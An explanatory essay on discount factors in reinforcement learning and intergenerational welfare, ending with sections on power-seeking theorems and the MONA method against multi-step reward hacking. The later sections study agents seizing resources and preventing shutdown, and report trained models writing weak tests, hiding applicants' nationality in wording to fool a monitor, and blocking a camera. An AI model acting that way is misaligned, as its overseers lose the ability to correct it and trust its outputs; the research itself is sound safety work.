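- A: 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, …
- B: 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, …

B spares the second generation and changes nothing else, so by the Pareto principle it is better than A. But both streams contain infinitely many 1s and infinitely many 0s, so we can rearrange the generations in A to get B by matching the nth 1 in A with the nth 1 in B for every n, and doing the same for the 0s. If rearranging generations doesn't change a stream's value, A and B are equally good.

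Most economists therefore use a weaker condition, anonymity. *On the Representation and Construction of Equitable Social Welfare Orders* (2020) traces it to Peter Diamond and defines it as indifference to swapping the wellbeing of any two generations. No finite number of swaps turns A into B, so anonymity avoids the contradiction. But Diamond showed in 1965 that no complete ranking satisfies anonymity, the Pareto principle and Koopmans's continuity condition.

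Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra dropped continuity in 2003 and found another conflict. No function W that gives each stream a single number can satisfy both anonymity and the Pareto principle, even if wellbeing can only be 0 or 1. One can prove this as follows:

1. List all the fractions between 0 and 1 as q₁, q₂, q₃, and so on. For any number x between 0 and 1, let S(x) be the stream in which generation n gets 1 if qₙ < x and 0 otherwise.
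2. Let S⁺(x) be the same stream with a single 0 changed to 1. By the Pareto principle W is higher for S⁺(x) than for S(x), so there is a gap between the two numbers.
3. If y is greater than x, then S(y) has all the 1s of S(x) and infinitely many more. One swap, if needed, moves the extra 1 in S⁺(x) to a place where S(y) also has a 1. By the Pareto principle, S(y) is then better than S⁺(x).
4. The gaps for different values of x therefore never overlap. Each gap contains a fraction, but there are more numbers x between 0 and 1 than there are fractions, which is a contradiction.

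Average reward gives a single number that stays the same when two generations are swapped, but it violates the Pareto principle because sparing one generation from harm does not change the average. Economists have looked for numerical functions that satisfy weaker versions of the principle, as in *A Social Welfare Function Satisfying Anonymity and Almost Weak Pareto* (2026).

A complete ranking does not have to come from a single number. Lars-Gunnar Svensson proved in 1980 that there are complete rankings that satisfy both anonymity and the Pareto principle, but his proof does not describe any of them, and a designer cannot program an objective that nobody can write down. Zame (2007), in *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?*, argues that putting such a ranking into practice is problematic, because the axioms used in almost all of formal economics do not settle whether one exists,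 and nobody could explicitly describe it if it did. Greinecker and Nielsen later found a counterexample to his first theorem, but they state that it leaves the paper's core results intact. Luc Lauwers similarly showed in 2010 that any such ranking implies the existence of a non-Ramsey set, which mathematicians can prove only with a non-constructive principle such as the axiom of choice.

### Ways around the impossibility

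These theorems assume that the ranking covers every possible stream, but a ranking can instead compare only some pairs. If two streams differ in only finitely many generations, as in the waste example, adding up the differences treats everyone equally and satisfies the Pareto principle.

Overtaking criteria, which Carl Christian von Weizsäcker introduced, cover more cases. One stream overtakes another if its running total is ahead at every step from some point on. Dumping leads by 1 until the harm occurs and is behind by 4 from then on, so treating overtakes it. The result would be the same for any harm greater than 1 and any finite delay. Bowling and colleagues use a similar rule in their account of the reward hypothesis. They prefer one policy to another if its expected total is at least as high at every step from some point on, which lets them include γ = 1 even if the totals grow without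 limit.

Overtaking leaves some pairs of reward streams unranked. One such pair is the rewards 1, −1, 1, −1, … and a single reward of ½. The first running total alternates between 1 and 0 while the second stays at ½, so neither stream overtakes the other. Both have a bias of ½, but the first has the higher discounted return at every γ below 1. Overtaking also doesn't provide a value function for learning algorithms to estimate. *On the Impossibility of Representing Infinite Utility Streams* (Crespo, Núñez and Rincón-Zapatero, 2007) proves that no function that assigns a single number to each stream can reproduce the overtaking ranking.

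Graciela Chichilnisky proposed a compromise in the 1990s that lets neither the present nor the distant future decide everything. It adds a discounted sum to a term that depends only on the long run. Using average reward for that term gives

θ · (discounted return) + (1 − θ) · (average reward)

with θ between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, the discounted return alone deters the factory from causing an endless leak from step 1,000 only if the leak does a harm of at least 232 per step. With θ = ½, a harm of 1 per step is enough. But this does nothing for the single harm of 5, which discounting reduces to 0.0002 and which leaves the average unchanged, so the factory still dumps.

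This criterion may also have no best policy. Suppose an agent earns 1 per step and can, at any time, give up one step's reward to earn 1.005 per step from then on. At γ = 0.99, this investment lowers the discounted return, but by less the later the agent makes it. The long-run term rises by the same amount whenever the agent invests. Investing one step later is therefore always better, but never investing is worse than investing at a sufficiently late date.

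The simplest reply is that the future is finite. If the date of the last generation is known, none of the theorems applies, and a plain sum satisfies both anonymity and the Pareto principle. The designer must then choose a horizon long enough to include every harm. If the end is certain but its date is unknown, she can model it as a terminal state and keep γ = 1.

A finite MDP can also avoid the problem without an end date. Because its states and actions are finite, it has finitely many deterministic policies, and the designer can rank them all by the average and the bias. The bias includes the delayed harm of 5 at full weight, and the designer does not have to work out how close to 1 to set a discount factor.

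## Discount rates that change over time or differ between people

With a constant γ, every step of delay reduces a reward's weight by the same proportion. People seem instead to mark rewards down steeply for a short delay and much less for each further delay. In *Exponential discounting anomalies*, Collins describes a study that asked how large a later prize would have to be to match $15 today. The median answers were $30 after three months, $60 after a year and $100 after three years, which imply yearly discount rates of 277%, 139% and 63%.

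The usual formula for this pattern is hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward after t steps has the weight

1 / (1 + kt)

A higher k means steeper discounting. At k = 0.01, a reward's weight is 0.5 after 100 steps and 0.09 after 1,000, whereas γ = 0.99 gives weights of 0.37 and 0.00004. The formula does not fit the answers above exactly, because k would have to fall from 4 per year for the shortest delay to 1.9 for the longest.

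Hyperbolic discounting gives distant harms much more weight than a constant γ with a similar effect over short delays. The break-even harm for a gain of 1 is 1 + kn, which grows linearly with the delay n instead of exponentially. With k = 0.01 and a delay of 1,000 steps, the break-even harm is 11. A harm of 5 counts as only 0.45, which is less than the gain of 1, so the factory still dumps its waste.

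### Preference reversal

Suppose the factory decides now what to do with waste that will arrive in 500 steps. At k = 0.01, the gain from dumping has a weight of 1/6 and counts as 0.17. The harm, now 1,500 steps away, has a weight of 1/16 and counts as 0.31, so the factory plans to treat the waste. But when the waste arrives, the gain counts as 1 and the harm as 0.45, so the factory dumps it. This switch, which economists call a preference reversal, happens 150 steps before the waste arrives, although nothing about the waste or the harm has changed.

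Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019) note in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* that many people would rather have $1 million today than $1.1 million tomorrow, but would choose $1.1 million in 366 days over $1 million in 365. No constant γ produces both choices, because a daily γ below about 0.909 favors the smaller sum both times and a higher one favors the larger sum both times.

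A constant γ avoids reversals because adding the same delay to both options multiplies their returns by the same factor. For example, 500 steps before the choice, dumping has a return of γ⁵⁰⁰(1 − 5γ¹⁰⁰⁰), which has the same sign as its return at the time of the choice, 1 − 5γ¹⁰⁰⁰. Fedus and colleagues credit Robert Strotz with showing in 1955 that no other discount function based only on delay has this property. For two rewards one step apart to keep their ranking as they come closer, whatever their sizes, each extra step of delay must multiply the weight by the same ratio γ, which gives weights of 1, γ, γ² and so on.

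### A constant but unknown risk

If γ is the chance of surviving each step, a known, constant risk leads to a constant γ. Sozou (1998), in *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates*, considers a risk of unknown size. Let λ be the hazard rate, so that the probability of surviving t steps is e^(−λt). If λ has an exponential distribution with mean k, the average probability of survival is

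∫₀^∞ (1/k)e^(−λ/k) · e^(−λt) dλ = (1/k) / (1/k + t) = 1 / (1 + kt)

which is the hyperbolic formula. The discount rate falls with delay because long survival is evidence of a low hazard. After s steps without a disaster, the expected hazard has dropped from k to k / (1 + ks).

An agent that takes this evidence into account does not reverse its preferences. By the time the waste arrives, the factory has survived 500 steps, which lowers its k from 0.01 to 0.0017. The harm 1,000 steps later then counts as 1.88, and the factory still treats the waste, as it had planned. A reversal happens only if the agent goes back to its original estimate at every decision. Sozou's derivation can therefore justify the hyperbolic weights but not the preference reversals.

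*A hyperbolic decay of subjective probability of obtaining delayed rewards* points out that the account also leaves out impatience, because it equates a delayed reward's value with its size times the probability of getting it. Like the argument from a known risk, the account does not cover harms that outlast the process.

### Learning values for many discount factors

Hyperbolic weights are awkward for a learning algorithm, because the Bellman equation relies on a constant ratio between one step and the next. Fedus and colleagues get around this by writing the hyperbolic weight as a mixture of constant discount factors:

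1 / (1 + kt) = ∫₀¹ w(γ) · γᵗ dγ, with w(γ) = (1/k) · γ^(1/k − 1)

For a fixed policy, the hyperbolic value of an action is the same mixture of its ordinary Q-values. The agent learns Q-values for a limited set of discount factors, using the usual Bellman update for each, and sums them with the weights w(γ). A single neural network produces all of them, so each additional discount factor adds little computation. However, if each Q-value assumes the policy best for its own γ, the sum may not be the value of any policy the agent could follow.

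Their first test, Pathworld, avoids that difficulty because the agent makes only one decision. It chooses a path, and path a gives a reward of a after a² steps. The agent trains without danger, but in evaluation it faces a constant risk of dying at each step. The experimenters draw a new risk for each episode from an exponential distribution with k = 0.05. Path 10 is then worth 10 / (1 + 0.05 × 100) = 1.67, but an agent with γ = 0.975 values it at 0.80.

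| Hazard in the evaluation | Agent's discounting | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential, k = 0.05 | Hyperbolic, k = 0.05 | 0.002 |
| Exponential, k = 0.05 | Hyperbolic, k = 0.1 | 0.493 |
| Exponential, k = 0.05 | Hyperbolic, k = 0.025 | 0.814 |
| Exponential, k = 0.05 | Constant, γ = 0.975 | 0.566 |
| Uniform, same mean | Hyperbolic, k = 0.05 | 0.235 |
| Uniform, same mean | Constant, γ = 0.975 | 0.266 |

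The hyperbolic agent is almost perfect when its assumption about the risk is exactly right, as the derivation predicts. When k is wrong by a factor of two or the risk has a different distribution, its advantage over the best constant γ tested is small or absent.

Fedus and colleagues also added the method to Rainbow, a strong learning agent for Atari video games, where it improved results in 14 of 19 games. But a version that learned the same set of Q-values and acted on only one of them did about as well. The improvement seems to come from learning about several time scales at once rather than from hyperbolic discounting.

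*When and Why Hyperbolic Discounting Matters for Reinforcement Learning Interventions* (Moore, Nofshin and colleagues, 2025) tests whether an AI system should model people as hyperbolic discounters. The system decides when to nudge a simulated person, who discounts hyperbolically, towards a distant goal such as keeping up physiotherapy. When the system had to learn how the person's actions change the state, it did better modelling the person with a constant discount factor γ of 1 / (1 + k) than with a hyperbolic model that used the correct k. With the hyperbolic model, the system predicted the person's values more accurately but missed more of the needed nudges. When it was given the true transition probabilities, the system with the hyperbolic model matched the best possible policy.

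Setting γ to 1 / (1 + k) gives the same weight as hyperbolic discounting after one step and a lower weight at every later step. The system therefore models people as more short-sighted than they are and tends to nudge them too often, which Moore and colleagues consider the less serious mistake. The same approximation would be dangerous for the factory because, at k = 0.01, it reduces the weight of a harm at step 1,000 from 0.09 to 0.00005.

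### Averaging constant rates

Sozou's result is one case of a more general pattern, in which a mixture of constant discount rates behaves like a single rate that falls over time. Weitzman (1998), in *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*, applies it to uncertainty about future interest rates. He argues that one should average the discount weights and not the rates themselves. Suppose the right rate is equally likely to be 0% or 4% a year:

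| Delay in years | Weight at 0% | Weight at 4% | Average weight | Equivalent constant rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.84 | 1.8% |
| 100 | 1 | 0.018 | 0.51 | 0.7% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.50 | 0.07% |

Weitzman proves that the discount rate always falls towards the lowest rate considered possible. The rate at any moment is an average of the possible rates, each weighted by its probability times the discount factor it implies by then. Compounding shrinks that factor fastest for the highest rates. After 100 years, the 4% scenario has less than 2% of the weight in the average, although the two scenarios are still equally likely.

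This can greatly change the weight of a distant harm. With steps of one year, a flat rate of 2% reduces the harm of 5 to 0.00000001, so the factory dumps its waste. With the even mix of 0% and 4%, the harm counts as 2.5, so the factory treats the waste. Any probability above 20% that the right rate is zero would be enough to make it do so. But with an even mix of 1% and 4%, the harm counts as only 0.0001. Over a thousand years, the decision depends almost entirely on the lowest plausible rate and the probability assigned to it.

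Weitzman also considers a case where the rate is known for the near future but uncertain for the distant future. The known rate still discounts everything that comes later. If that rate is 2% for the first century and the even mix applies after that, the harm counts as 0.34, and the factory dumps. The result also requires low rates to persist. If rates keep returning to a long-run average, Weitzman expects the result to hold for distant centuries at best, not for distant millennia.

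His model concerns the return on capital, so it applies to rewards that measure money or goods. It is not obvious which quantity to average. An investment of 1 grows in 100 years to 1 at a rate of 0% and to 55 at 4%. The average is 28, equivalent to a constant rate of 3.3%, and over longer periods the equivalent rate rises towards the highest rate instead of falling towards the lowest. Economists call this the Weitzman–Gollier puzzle. Christian Gollier and Weitzman later reconciled the two calculations by accounting for how much extra money is worth to people in each scenario, and the resulting rate still falls as the period lengthens.

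In *Gamma Discounting*, Weitzman (2001) extended the idea from uncertainty to disagreement. He surveyed 2,160 economists and found that their opinions differ so widely that the combined rate falls significantly over time, even if each of them believes in a constant rate. The distinction matters for preference reversals. When people are unsure about a fact, evidence can shift the probabilities and a plan can allow for this in advance, but evidence may never settle a disagreement about how much the future should count. Someone who averages the economists' views again every year, always with the same weights, will plan to be patient in later years but won't be when those years arrive.

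### The Procrastinator's Peril

Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, shows that this can happen with only two objectives, even when each has a constant discount factor. His example, the Procrastinator's Peril, is an agent that can either work or play at each step. Play has a reward of 0.5 and γ = 0.5, because its pleasure is mostly in the present. Work has a reward of 0.3 and γ = 0.9. The agent values a plan by adding the two discounted returns:

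| Plan | Return from play | Return from work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Always work | 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 0.50 | 2.70 | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 0.75 | 2.43 | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow on. Playing today gains 0.5 and loses 0.3, while playing tomorrow would gain only 0.25 and lose 0.27, as valued today. But when tomorrow comes, the agent again compares a gain of 0.5 with a loss of 0.3, so it plays again and puts off work by another day. It ends up always playing, which is the worst plan in the table.

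Giving harm a higher discount factor than profit is meant to protect people in the future, but it can cause the same problem of plans that the agent never carries out. Suppose a new load of waste arrives at the factory at every step, and γ is 0.99 for profits and 0.998 for harm. The harm from dumping today's load counts as 0.68, less than the gain of 1, so the factory dumps it. For a load that arrives in 100 steps, the gain counts as 0.37 and the harm as 0.55. The factory therefore plans to treat every load from step 49 on, but at each step it postpones that date by one more step, so it never stops dumping.

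### Why no common discount factor works

Pitis proves that the problem is not specific to adding up returns. He places four conditions on any method of combining several parties' preferences:

- The preferences of each party, and the combined preferences, satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms.
- All of them are dynamically consistent.
- If every party is indifferent between two prospects, so are the combined preferences (Pareto indifference).
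- The method works for any set of individual preferences, and each party's preferences can make a difference to the result.

No combined preference over states and policies meets all four conditions if there are at least three policies, none of which is a mixture of the other two. The parties can be people, generations or the competing aims of one person.

To see why, take two parties with discount factors γ₁ and γ₂, and let γ_Σ be the discount factor of the combined preferences. Harsanyi's theorem implies that the combined value is a weighted sum of the two parties' values, with the same weights w₁ and w₂ in every state. Now compare two plans that begin with the same action and differ only afterwards. Let D₁ and D₂ be the differences between them, as each party values them after the action. One can calculate the combined difference before the action by discounting for each party and then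 adding up, or by adding up and then discounting. The two results must agree:

w₁γ₁D₁ + w₂γ₂D₂ = γ_Σ(w₁D₁ + w₂D₂)

If only the second party is indifferent between two plans, D₂ is 0 and the equation gives γ_Σ = γ₁. If only the first party is indifferent between another two plans, the equation gives γ_Σ = γ₂. Both can be true only if the parties have the same discount factor. In the Procrastinator's Peril, γ_Σ would have to equal both 0.5 and 0.9.

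When all parties share a discount factor, a weighted sum of their rewards meets the conditions. Pitis therefore raises the possibility of an "objective" time preference, which a designer would apply to everyone regardless of their own. For someone who thinks pure time preference is unjustified, this would be a discount rate of zero for everyone's wellbeing. But the combined preferences would then not reflect the discounting that some parties want.

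### Weights that shrink

Pitis's way out is to let the weights depend on the past. After every step, each party's weight shrinks by its own discount factor:

new wᵢ ∝ wᵢ · γᵢ

In the Procrastinator's Peril, both weights start at 1. After the first step, the weight is 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work. Playing again would gain 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and lose 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, so the agent now works. After ten steps, play has only 0.3% of the total weight, and the agent keeps working, following the plan that looked best at the start.

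The rewards are no longer Markov in the original states, because the same act of playing counts for less later on. Adding one number per party to the state, its current weight, makes the problem an ordinary MDP again, so the designer does not need to record the whole history.

The more patient party gains influence over time even if nobody's views change. Suppose a designer gives a weight of 0.9 to a moral theory with γ = 0.99 and 0.1 to one that does not discount, and a new load of waste arrives at every step. The first theory values dumping the first load at about 1 and the second at about −4, so the combined value is about 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 4 = 0.5. If the weights never changed, the factory would dump every load. If the discounting theory's weight instead shrinks by a factor of 0.99 at each step, it falls below 0.4 after 81 steps, and the factory treats its waste from then on. Weitzman's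 proof that the lowest discount rate comes to dominate uses the same mechanism.

### Who decides later?

With shrinking weights, the agent follows whatever plan was best at the first step, so its preferences at that step determine what it does at every later one. Pitis calls this a first-period dictatorship and notes that it is almost what dynamic consistency means. On day 100, the procrastinator's playful side wants to play that day as much as it wanted to play on day 1, but it no longer has any influence.

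Giving every generation a positive weight does not solve the problem if there are infinitely many generations. When utilities are bounded, the weights must add up to a finite total, so all the generations after some point together have almost no weight. A finite number of early generations can then determine the choice, whatever later generations prefer. Another option is to choose the policy with the best long-run average, which here means always working. This treats all dates alike but conflicts with the Pareto principle, because playing once at the start would benefit the first decision-maker and harm nobody.

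Pitis proposes a compromise that he calls historical discounting. At each step, the agent mixes the weights it has inherited with the weights it would use if it were starting afresh:

new wᵢ = η · wᵢ · γᵢ / γ_Σ + (1 − η) · fresh wᵢ

At η = 1, the agent follows its first plan forever. At η = 0, it chooses at each step using only its current preferences, and the procrastinator never works. At values in between, the influence of past preferences fades gradually.

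To test the idea, Pitis lets the procrastinator's tastes change. Over the first ten steps, the agent gradually stops wanting to play all the time and comes to want to play once every ten steps. The last column shows how good the resulting behaviour is by the standards of the first step:

| η | What the agent does | Value at the first step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Plays for 5 steps, then every 10 steps | 2.635 |
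| 0.9 | Plays once, works for 14 steps, then plays every 10 steps | 3.105 |
| 1 | Plays once, then always works | 3.200 |

At η = 0.9, the first decision-maker gets 97% of the value of its best plan, and the agent still adapts to the later preferences. The first decision-maker discounts the distant future so heavily that losing control of it reduces that value only slightly.

The compromise works less well when the later steps are the ones that need protection. In the example with two moral theories, let γ_Σ be 1. At η = 0.98, the fresh weights keep restoring the discounting theory's influence, which settles at about 0.60. The factory dumps every load because this is above 0.4. It eventually stops dumping only if η is above 0.992.

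That figure also depends on γ_Σ, which the theory does not determine. When the weights only shrink, just the ratio between them matters, so γ_Σ does not affect the agent's choices. But historical discounting adds new weights of a fixed size, which makes the scale matter too. If γ_Σ is 0.99 instead of 1, the factory eventually stops dumping at any η above 0.982. At η = 0.985, it therefore dumps for ever if γ_Σ is 1 but eventually treats its waste if γ_Σ is 0.99. Pitis regards the choice of γ_Σ as a moral question and leaves it unanswered, and he warns against accepting a solution merely because it seems to work.

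## Far-sighted agents with a wrong reward

Raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 makes the factory treat its waste. But a higher γ gives more weight to every distant reward, including any that the designer got wrong.

Suppose the agent that runs the factory can take control of the river's water supply by giving up a reward of 1 per step for 100 steps. Control then brings an extra reward of 1 per step forever. The discounted loss is (1 − γ¹⁰⁰) / (1 − γ) and the discounted gain is γ¹⁰⁰ / (1 − γ), so taking control increases the agent's total discounted reward if γ¹⁰⁰ is more than ½, which means a γ above about 0.993.

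| γ | Discounted cost | Discounted gain | Return from taking control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10.0 | 0.0003 | −10.0 |
| 0.99 | 63.4 | 36.6 | −26.8 |
| 0.999 | 95.2 | 904.8 | 809.6 |
| 0.9999 | 99.5 | 9,900.5 | 9,801 |

Now suppose that the agent's control also does 2 units of harm to the town at every step, forever, and that the designer never thought of this. If she had included the harm in the reward function, taking control would have a return of −1 / (1 − γ), and the agent would refuse at any γ. With the faulty reward function that omits it, an agent with γ = 0.99 leaves the water supply alone because the benefit comes too late, while an agent with γ = 0.999 takes over.

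With these numbers, no γ makes the agent both treat its waste and leave the water supply alone, because it treats the waste only when γ is above 0.9984, and at those values it also takes control of the water supply. If taking control required 1,000 steps instead of 100, the agent would do it only when γ was above 0.9993, so γ = 0.999 would make it treat its waste and leave the water supply alone. But the designer could find that safe range only if she already knew about the plan, and then she could add the missing harm to the reward function instead.

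### Power as average attainable value

Control of a water supply helps a factory make money, and it might help with many other goals too. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, ask what optimal policies usually look like when one does not know the reward function. They define the power of a state as the agent's ability to achieve a range of goals from there:

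POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ · E[ V*(s) − R(s) ]

The expectation averages over many possible reward functions R, and V*(s) is the optimal value of state s under each one. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent cannot change the reward for its current state. The factor (1 − γ)/γ turns the remaining sum into a weighted average of future rewards, which stays finite as γ approaches 1.

Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that is permanently off stays in one state, so its power is ½, the average reward of a single state. An agent that can either stay where it is or move to one other state and stay there has a power of ⅔, the average of the larger of two states' rewards.

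This measure assumes that the agent always finds the best policy. Some policy picks the winning lottery ticket, but we wouldn't normally say that a ticket buyer has the power to win. Turner and colleagues therefore suggest a variant that uses the best policy the agent knows.

### Keeping options open

Suppose an agent can either let its operators switch it off permanently or keep running in state A. From A it can move to state B, and it can stay in either state indefinitely. There are six ways to assign rewards of 1, 2 and 3 to the three states "off", A and B. Running is best in three of them if γ is below 0.5, and in four if γ is above 0.5.

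The arrangement in which patience changes the agent's choice gives a reward of 2 to "off", 1 to A and 3 to B. State B has the highest reward, but the agent has to pass through A to reach it, and only a patient agent will do so.

Turner and colleagues prove a general version. Suppose that the futures open to the agent after one action include a relabelled copy of those open after another, and that the agent cannot reach either set of futures in any other way. Then for any set of rewards and any γ from 0 to 1, the first action is optimal in at least as many arrangements of those rewards as the second. The proof swaps the rewards of matching states to pair each arrangement in which the second action is better with one in which the first is better.

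This tendency can be harmless or even useful. Based on the same theorem, Turner and colleagues expect a robot crossing a room not to break a vase straight away, because breaking it would leave the robot with fewer options.

### Shutdown and a discount factor near 1

The theorem for all γ requires an exact copy, including the timing of each step, and few realistic environments contain one. The requirement is much weaker if the agent maximises average reward, because then only where it ends up matters. Turner and colleagues prove that, for most arrangements of the rewards, such an agent avoids ending up in any particular state if there are others in which it could stay for ever. For example, if it could stay off for ever or stay in any of 99 other states, and all the rewards differ, being off is best in only one arrangement in a hundred. In the video game Pac-Man, most reward functions therefore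 favour staying alive, even though most of them look nothing like the game's score.

A finite penalty does not change the long-run average reward, so an agent that maximizes average reward disregards the size of any finite penalty for avoiding shutdown. With γ below 1, the size matters. Suppose the factory's agent gets 1 per step while it runs and 0 when it is off. Staying on is then worth about 100 at γ = 0.99 and 1,000 at γ = 0.999. If preventing a shutdown carries a penalty of 300, the agent lets its operators switch it off at γ = 0.99 but prevents the shutdown at γ = 0.999.

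Turner and colleagues conjecture that when γ is close to 1, optimal policies tend to gather resources at the expense of everyone else in the environment. They have not proved this:

| Claim | Objective | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Most arrangements favour an action whose futures include a copy of another's | Any γ from 0 to 1 | Proved |
| Most arrangements favour not ending up in any one given state, such as "off" | Average reward | Proved, if the agent has other states to stay in |
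| An action that leads to more power at γ = 1 also does so just below 1 | γ close to 1 | Proved |
| Optimal policies tend to gather resources at others' expense | γ close to 1 | Conjectured |
| The main conclusions also hold for trained agents that are not optimal | Not specified | Expected |

The more powerful option is also not always better. In one of their examples, an action that leads to more power (¾ instead of ⅔) is optimal for only a third of reward functions, because for the rest it is a detour.

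Turner's *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) extends the theory beyond optimal policies to a wide range of decision procedures whose goals a designer can redirect by changing their parameters. Turner also estimates about a 70% chance that unaligned AI will wipe out humanity within fifty years unless the field of AI changes course. This estimate is his own judgment and does not follow from the theorems.

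### Is power-seeking the default?

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, denies that such theorems support a forecast of catastrophe. An agent may not pursue power even if power would help it achieve a goal, because it can have other goals. For example, Thorstad would find more money useful but would not rob a bank, even if he could get away with it. To predict a catastrophe, one would have to show that many agents would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently.

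At most, the shutdown result suggests that an agent with a harmful plan would resist being switched off. It leaves open whether agents will have such plans. A preference for keeping options open does not show that they will, either. Thorstad cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who argues that disempowering humans might reduce an agent's options by leaving it fewer others to interact with. Power in Turner and colleagues' sense is also just as useful to an agent that wants to save the whales.

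Thorstad also objects to counting states. He imagines replacing the "off" state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can move around in but never leave. In the example with A and B, a Dreamland of 98 states would contain the best state in 98% of arrangements. If agents did prefer to go there, designers would have an easy way to make them harmless. If they instead recognised that the states in Dreamland are much alike, we could infer little about their behaviour from the number of states, and that would apply to shutdown too.

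The second possibility seems more plausible, and it is a serious problem for any argument that depends on how a modeller divides the world into states. But it doesn't affect the factory's agent, which resists shutdown because its own reward function gives it a reward of 1 per step for running and 0 for being off.

Thorstad's last objection is that an agent maximises the rewards it has, not rearrangements of them. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers would make him a robber, but he doesn't have his current values by mere luck. Adding blackmail and murder to the list creates many more arrangements that favour crime, but doesn't make him any more likely to commit a crime. Training may likewise make harmful goals unlikely, however many are possible. Turner and colleagues partly agree. They note that designers usually try to specify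 a good reward function, but add that it may still be hard to find one that does not encourage harmful power-seeking.

Researchers also disagree about how badly wrong a reward function is likely to be. Thorstad asked the language model GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When he asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research, it answered no and gave moral reasons. Turner had already responded to this kind of argument in his dissertation, where he argued that a system may know what people want and still do whatever its objective favours. An answer to a hypothetical question is also weak evidence of what a model would do after training on a faulty reward.

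### A partial defence without discounting

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, replies to Gallow and to an earlier version of Thorstad's paper. His model has no discount factor. The agent makes a finite series of choices and cares only about the final outcome. Its preferences are random, in the sense that no outcome is more likely than another to be its favourite, no preference is impossible, and it is almost never indifferent between all outcomes. A position gives the agent more power if it can bring about a wider range of lotteries, which are sets of probabilities for the outcomes. Tarsney makes "wider" precise in three ways:

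| What the more powerful position offers | How often the random agent chooses it over the other |
|---|---|
| All the lotteries of the other position and some more | More than half the time |
| All the lotteries of the other position and every small variation on them | Almost always |
| A relabelled copy of the other position's lotteries and some more | At least half the time |

A simple case shows why the last result is weaker. One path gives probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 for outcomes 1, 2 and 3. The other lets the agent choose between two lotteries over the same outcomes, one with probabilities of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 and the other with 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. The second path offers more choice, but the agent takes it only if it prefers outcome 2 to outcome 1, which happens half the time.

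Survival fits the first two definitions because an agent that stays alive can usually get the same result as a dead one by doing nothing. Free information also fits because the agent can ignore it. Gallow had objected that defining power as the ability to pursue one's ends without cost makes it useful by definition. Tarsney answers that his results also imply that agents may accept some cost or risk to gain power.

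He concedes that real choices almost always open some options and close others. He also proves that no notion of power that most agents would pursue can rank all the options an agent might face. The theory predicts more when an agent has a chance of gaining nearly absolute power.

Tarsney uses random preferences to represent ignorance about an agent's goals, whereas Thorstad thinks that training gives us some knowledge of them. The two sides therefore disagree about how confident designers can be, before they deploy an agent, that training has removed any tendency to seek power. Tarsney leaves open whether this will be hard.

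### Short-sighted agents with far-sighted approval

A designer who doesn't trust her reward function can instead make the agent short-sighted. With γ = 0, the agent never gives up a reward now to gain control later. But it ignores the leak from its waste, unless the immediate reward accounts for all the predicted harm.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, let an overseer provide that forecast. In their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, the agent learns to choose the action that maximises

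r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a)

Here r_I is the ordinary reward for the current step, and r_A is the overseer's approval, an estimate of how much the action improves later prospects. The overseer has to make this estimate without observing what the action leads to.

The method targets multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high reward for unwanted behaviour by taking several steps that only work together. For example, an agent might take over the water supply through a plan whose first 100 steps each give a reward of −1. Under the method, it takes those steps only if the overseer approves of them strongly enough to make up for the loss. Farquhar and colleagues prove that the agent has an incentive to influence its current state, reward and approval, but not any later ones. It can still benefit from misleading the overseer about what it is doing now.

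If the approval equals the expected value of acting optimally from the next state onward, the two terms add up to Pitis's reward for γ = 0, so the agent acts optimally over the long term. Farquhar and colleagues also prove that if the approval instead equals the value of continuing as some expert would, the agent does at least as well as that expert. Both results are about performance according to the reward function, so if the approval copies a mistake in that function, the agent acts on the mistake.

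### How the method performed

Farquhar and colleagues compared their method with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments, using the same rewards for both. In two of the environments, the agent was the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash and each episode had two steps.

In the programming environment, the model first wrote ten tests for a problem and then wrote code to pass them. It was rewarded for writing valid, correct tests, even if they did not cover the whole problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write simple tests that poor code could pass. The short-sighted agent earned a lower measured reward, but its code did better on separate, high-quality tests. Each method had ten training runs. The model was already good at programming, so the experimenters told it to act as a "bad programmer" to leave room for improvement.

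In the other language-model environment, the model rewrote each loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decided from the rewritten text alone. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. In the artificial data, nationality predicted the correct decision 100% of the time and cash flow 70% of the time.

After ordinary training, the agent scored higher than is possible without using nationality, yet the monitor's penalties stayed below 0.002 on a scale of 0 to 1. The agent had learned to hide nationality in its wording. It described a Welsh applicant who earned $61,468 and spent $61,113 as having a "very low debt-to-income ratio", but an English applicant with the same figures as having "very little disposable income". When the experimenters changed only the nationalities, the ordinary agent's performance dropped sharply. The short-sighted agent's performance did not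 change, and its score was about the best possible without using nationality. Each method had five training runs.

The third environment was a small grid where the agent had to push one box into a hole. It received a reward of 1 for each box it pushed in and lost 0.01 per step. A camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in, so an agent could block the camera with one box and then push in both. Without discounting, this strategy earns more reward if it takes fewer than 100 extra steps. The short-sighted agent did not learn to block the camera, but agents that planned over more steps did.

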